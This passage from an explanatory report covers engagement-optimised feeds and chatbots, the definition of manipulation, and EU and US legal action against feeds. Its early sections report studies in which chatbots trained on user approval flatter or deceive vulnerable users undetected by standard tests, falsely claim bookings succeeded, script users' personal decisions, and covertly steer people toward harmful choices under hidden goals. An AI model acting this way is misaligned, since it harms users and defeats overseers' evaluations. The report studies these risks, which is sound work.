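|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Flatter everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Flatter only the 20 | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting vulnerable users raises total approval by less than 2%, so a company that looked only at the average would see a slightly better model. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original.

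Two remedies often failed. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began talking people out of their trips.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot could influence someone and receive that person's rating almost at once. Unlike the simulated feeds, it did not need a long horizon to be rewarded for changing people.

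Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harm. They concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a harmful strategy and keep it hidden, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward that strategy.

### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The researchers used software to find exchanges that might weaken a person's own judgement by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for them or scripting personal decisions. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Even the most common kind of severe case, which risked distorting a person's beliefs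 about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, across subjects. Approval was well below average when people had acted on Claude's words or judgements, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. It was above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief, so users seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm only once they have noticed it.

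People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample may be unusual. The data also cannot show how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provide that comparison. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a less flattering one. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the worse advice.

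### A month with a companion

First impressions can also mislead a company about what people will enjoy later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 2,028 British adults. The researchers assigned them to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, controlling the warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

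In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the colder ones. People with a warm version still reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference grew. They got no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

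Wanting something more while enjoying it less resembles a habit. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Letting the model remember past conversations did not change how much people liked it.

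Users' own traits and circumstances also matter. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more, or were more attracted to it, became more emotionally dependent. Loneliness may also lead people to chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which analyses interviews and conversations, includes one person who felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A survey that found heavy users to be lonelier would therefore not show that the chatbot had made them lonelier.

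### When the assistant has a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how far a chatbot can steer people's decisions when instructed to. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about shopping or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

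The assistants all ran on GPT-4o and were given the participant's personality scores. One had instructions to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Shopping: switched to a harmful option | Shopping: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
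|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different shopping figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics added little because GPT-4o could already persuade people without it.

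The products had no brands and nobody spent money, so participants had little reason to check what the assistant told them. A real buyer could read reviews or ask a friend. The researchers also instructed the assistant to manipulate participants, so the trial shows what a chatbot can do when told to, but doesn't test whether training on user approval would produce the same behaviour.

It does show that user approval may be a poor safeguard, because a thumbs-down button would have caught few cases of manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the shopping problems, only 13% of those with the hidden-goal assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also used the tactics.

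### What companies say they optimise

Meta's character team says it optimises for engagement. OpenAI says it combines rewards for replies that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and liked by users. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that ChatGPT needed better personalisation, speed and reliability, according to Newsday.

OpenAI now also earns money from attention. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that within 200 days of its launch, advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, which helps pay for the free version. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company says ads do not influence answers and that it keeps them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations.

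The software that chooses ChatGPT's advertisements works much like a feed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, finds advertisements that match, and uses a language model to suggest others. Advertisers can send back data on purchases. If OpenAI trains the selection on those purchases, it will create a feedback loop in the advertisements, even though a separate system writes the answers.

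Separating the two systems prevents an advertiser from buying a sentence in Ana's reply, but OpenAI still has an interest in her coming back, since more conversations leave more room for advertisements. Whether that interest affects the answers depends on how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when it trains and selects its models, which it has not disclosed.

### The step nobody has observed

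Meta's tests show directly that user ratings can change a model, and the randomised experiments show that a model can change people's choices, intentions and attachment. No study has shown both that people changed by a chatbot rate replies differently as a result and that this difference affects the next model, so that part of the loop is an inference.

Researchers could test part of this loop by randomly assigning people to use either a flattering model or a plainer one for a month, then asking everyone to rate the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the first group liked flattery more than the second, engineers could train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the two models.

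Over a month, the people in Kirk and colleagues' study came to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more. If they had supplied the ratings used to train the next model, they would have favoured warmth less strongly by the end of the month, and the loop would have partly corrected itself.

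## When does steering count as manipulation, and what does the law require?

A feed can change someone without wronging them. Teachers, friends and advertisements change people too, and people welcome much of that influence. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but authorities in Europe and the United States have already started to act against feeds.

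The main accounts of manipulation differ on the following hypothetical case. Ana's feed orders videos only by how long it predicts she will watch them. She watches longer when a video makes her angry, so the feed shows her more videos of that kind. No engineer asked for this, and the software has no label for anger.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. Persuasion gives people reasons to consider, and coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but both happen in the open. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but temptation and guilt can also work without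 any false belief.

On this account, the same message can be harmless or manipulative depending on who sees it and when. A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is ordinary information. It becomes manipulative if software shows it only to people it suspects of being depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The longer *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, discusses a leaked 2017 Facebook document. An Australian newspaper reported that the document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless" and let advertisers target them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements.

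Ana's feed exploits a weakness if anger makes it harder for her to stop watching. The influence is also hidden, since she may know that the feed is personalised without knowing that it favours videos that anger her. It is less clear that anyone intended this, because the engineers wanted long viewing times and nobody set out to make Ana angry. The definition would fit much better if a researcher at the company later noticed the pattern and managers kept it because it increased viewing times.

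Susser and colleagues would object even if the videos led Ana to a political cause that she came to value. They argue that manipulation harms the way a person makes decisions, whatever the outcome, because people want to act for reasons they recognise as their own. They accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh this harm.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers software that manipulates people without its designers intending it. It identifies four features that a definition of manipulation could use and explains the difficulties with each.

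To check whether a system has an incentive to influence someone, researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the person's state of mind. Ana's feed has such a path because the video makes her angry, anger keeps her watching, and watching earns reward. The incentive exists even if the system optimizes only for short-term reward, because the same video produces both the anger and the extra minutes. Carroll and colleagues think incentives like this may partly explain the spread of angry posts and clickbait, which platforms have had to deliberately rank lower. But having an incentive to influence someone isn't enough to show that a system is manipulating them.

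Intent would separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Under one definition they review, based on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Ana's feed could have shown other videos, and it predicts her viewing time, records it and is rewarded for it. By this definition, it intends to make her watch longer. It doesn't observe her anger, so it may not intend to make her angry. Researchers could look inside the network for a pattern of activity that tracks anger, but they have no agreed way to decide when such a pattern amounts to a plan.

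Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without knowing it if they pursue a goal and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewards watch time and never checks what keeps people watching might meet that standard of intent.

Steering can be more or less covert. Ana might not know that software ranks the videos, how it ranks them, or what it has learned about her, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single rule can determine which kind of ignorance matters. The company may not know what the system has learned either. Asking Ana would not settle how covert the steering is, partly because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

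Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Ana may lose sleep, or she may be glad to learn about an injustice. Whether she was harmed also depends on what she would have seen instead, such as a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or nothing. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would also cover software that orders maths exercises to help students learn.

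The accounts disagree most clearly if Ana finds out how her feed influences her. Suppose she reads an accurate explanation of it, dislikes what it does and keeps scrolling. For Susser and colleagues, this is no longer successful manipulation, because the influence is no longer hidden. Carroll and colleagues would call the influence persuasion if she knew about it and accepted it, and coercion if she knew but did not accept it. "Coercion" is an odd word here, since Ana can close the app. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how the influence works, if someone deliberately changes their preferences without permission.

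*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, requires the system's objective to be hidden as well. X has published the weights in its ranking score, so its users can look up what the feed rewards. But they cannot see that, for one of them, the system can earn that reward most easily by provoking anger. A definition that covers only hidden objectives would miss Ana's case.

### Does a feed simply give people what they choose?

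A platform could reply that Ana watches these videos because she wants to. She can scroll past or close the app, yet she watches to the end. Economists call a preference shown by a person's choices "revealed" and one the person reports "stated". Ana can tell a survey that she would rather see something else without having to act on it, and her answer may depend on how the question is worded. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube, which gives the platform's view some support. The platform could also fairly object that a company that overrode Ana's choices for her own good would be steering her too.

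*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The host means well but has mistaken behaviour for preference.

They model this by giving each person an impulsive side and a considered side. Each video appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and if it does, the person automatically watches the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides. It wants another video with probability q, and once it has had enough, further videos have no value to it. Every video also takes time that the person could have spent on something else.

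Suppose, with invented figures, that a video Ana still wants is worth 2 to her and that the time it takes is worth 1. The model then gives

net value of a visit = (2 − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term is her gain from the videos she wanted, and the second is the time she loses by watching more after she has had enough.

| Chance of wanting another (q) | Chance of an impulsive next video (p) | Average videos per visit | Net value to Ana |
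|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | +6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | +20 |

As the feed gets better at appealing to impulse, Ana's visits nearly triple in length and become worth less to her. At p = 0.95 she would be better off never opening the app. In the model, her considered side decides whether to open it, so she quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

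Visits of 19 and 20 videos look almost the same in a log, but one is worth 1 to Ana and the other 20. Because people have an impulsive side, the platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of visit took place. If they didn't, longer visits would mean happier users, and the platform's response would be right. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform makes this mistake even though it wants only to make its users happy.

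The model assumes that a person's real wishes are those of their considered side, which some people would dispute. It also allows that appealing to impulse can be harmless. Some videos that people watch on impulse are also good for them, just as a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. Data would be needed to show how often impulse overrides people's considered wishes on a real feed.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

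In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what people said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed without displaying them, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

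The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, which partly supports the view that a feed gives people what they want. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because a company would want people to enjoy themselves and come back. The tweets it chose did make readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and readers felt worse about their political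 opponents after reading them.

These results fit the idea that engagement partly reflects impulse, but they don't prove it. Milli and colleagues did not measure whether each person lingered on the tweets they said they did not want. People may also have given answers they thought reflected well on them. Their answers probably involved little deliberation, since they gave a quick yes or no to twenty tweets in a row. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

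The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Half of the available tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results.

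A feed based on what people say they want therefore differs from one based on what they do, and both are biased. People who say they want to read attacks on their opponents may be sincere.

### Why permission matters

Ashton and Franklin say that people have preferences about how their tastes change, as well as about which tastes they end up with. Most people are happy to change by learning or practising, but object when somebody else changes them without asking. For example, a student who asks a recommender to get him interested in mathematics has nothing to object to if he ends up loving it, but someone whose feed produced the same interest without her knowledge might resent how it happened, even if she is pleased with the result.

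Permission also helps settle which preference shifts to penalise, a problem that the earlier technical penalties could not solve. Nobody else has to decide whether an interest in chess is good for Ana if she can decide for herself. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content beforehand. They also suggest that a system could show people what it has inferred about them. If Ana's feed displayed the message "you seem to want videos that make you angry", she could say that it was wrong, or that it was right but she wished it weren't.

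It also matters when a platform asks for permission. If Ana approves after a year of angry videos, the videos may have caused her approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking again after any change whether they approve of it. Ashton and Franklin expect such wishes to be more stable than momentary tastes. Passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy.

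A company that earns money from attention has a reason to avoid asking people how much time they want to spend, or to ignore their answers. Permission also requires some understanding of the change. Clicking "accept" on a long privacy notice barely counts as permission, and a company that cannot predict how its feed will affect Ana cannot properly inform her.

### Which parts of the loop the law covers

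Several laws and court cases now apply to feeds, but they intervene at different points in the loop.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques | In effect since February 2025 | How a system acts on its predictions |
| EU duty to offer a feed without profiling | In effect | Use of a person's record to rank items |
| EU finding on TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary | How long people keep watching and responding |
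| EU finding on Facebook's and Instagram's addictive design | Probably preliminary | How long people keep watching and responding |
| EU finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Preliminary | Responses that bring more of the same content |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Both companies have appealed | How long people keep watching and responding |
| Meta's settlement with American states | Agreed in August 2026 | Time spent, and use of teenagers' records to rank items |
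| Australian right to opt out of algorithms | Proposed | Use of a person's record to rank items |

### The AI Act's harm threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The Act's introductory notes describe significant harm as a serious effect on physical health, mental health or finances. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar harm threshold.

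The ban probably wouldn't cover Ana's feed if the harm is an hour of irritation each evening. A feed that learned to keep a depressed teenager watching videos about self-harm would come much closer to being banned. In either case, a regulator would have to prove what the person would have done otherwise, which is hard.

The word "purposefully" is also open to interpretation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before legislators agreed the final text, proposes that software can act purposefully without reasoning as a human does, if its behaviour produces an outcome systematically rather than by chance. On that reading, a feed could purposefully use a manipulative technique that no engineer had planned. If courts instead require the company itself to have had that purpose, the ban will be much harder to apply to techniques a system learned by itself.

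### A feed without a profile

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour.

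For anyone who chooses this version, the duty breaks the link between their recorded responses and what they see next. It doesn't require a chronological feed, so a platform could show everyone the same popular videos, which might still make many people angry. The platform can also leave the profiled feed as the default, which most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had kept. Australia's proposed right to opt out of algorithms would break the same link, and its effect would also depend on how many people used it.

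### Addictive design and rabbit holes

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has used this requirement to challenge how feeds work.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaks the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*, reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling can put people on "autopilot" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. This affects the stage of the loop at which people respond, because without a natural stopping point they watch more and the system collects more data, whatever it predicts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The maximum fine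 is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

*EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar finding against the two Meta platforms on 10 July 2026. Although the headline doesn't say so, this finding was probably preliminary too, because the DSA requires the Commission to send a company preliminary findings and let it respond before making a decision.

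A second TikTok case concerns the feedback loop itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the Commission objects that TikTok recommends more of a type of content the more a person interacts with it. It considers this harmful when the content concerns subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of these risks itself but had not analysed them properly or put adequate safeguards in place.

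TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives people direct control over what they see. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, quotes this reply and contrasts it with research by Amnesty International, the human rights organisation she writes for. In that research, a child's account shown a few sad videos could be receiving a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. In the experiments with automated accounts described earlier, TikTok's "Not interested" button worked well when pressed persistently, which a depressed teenager may not do.

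Amnesty's research is good evidence that the recommendations change quickly, but it cannot show how much they affect a viewer's mental health. The Commission may not need evidence of that effect, because it accuses TikTok of failing to adequately assess and reduce a risk. A case under the AI Act's ban, however, would have to show actual or likely harm.

Dittmer criticises the DSA for relying on companies' own reports and leaving regulators to prove that something is wrong. She wants forthcoming European laws, the Digital Fairness Act and the EU Kids Act, to set binding design standards and make companies prove they meet them. One standard she proposes is a feed based on preferences that people expressly state. If the Twitter simulation is any guide, such a feed would be calmer but might show people fewer posts from the other side of politics.

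### American juries and settlements

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman of 20, who said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the judge refused requests for a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, so the verdict is not final.

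Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what other people post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the woman's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. These features affect how long people stay, so the verdict does little to settle whether a company is liable for what its ranking system learned to show someone.

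Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform at all, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial. Meta is right that teenage mental health is complex, but the jury did not have to find that the apps were the only cause. The jury's decision was about one woman, so it does not show how large the average effect is.

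One day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a larger case with 52 attorneys general from American states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists changes for teenagers including a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and an option to use a non-personalised feed.

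The time limits reduce how often a teenager's viewing and the recommendations can influence each other, including during most of the hours when the bedtime campaign raised late-night viewing in China, but they don't change the ranking. The feed option changes the ranking only for teenagers who choose it.

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers think a law or court order imposing the same changes would be unconstitutional. A settlement avoids that constitutional test because the company agrees to the terms. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) objects to how the payments work. About $5 billion of Meta's money depends on the states persuading its competitors to make similar commitments. TikTok's later settlement with Alabama has a similar condition. The state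 received $116.2 million at once and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its rivals.
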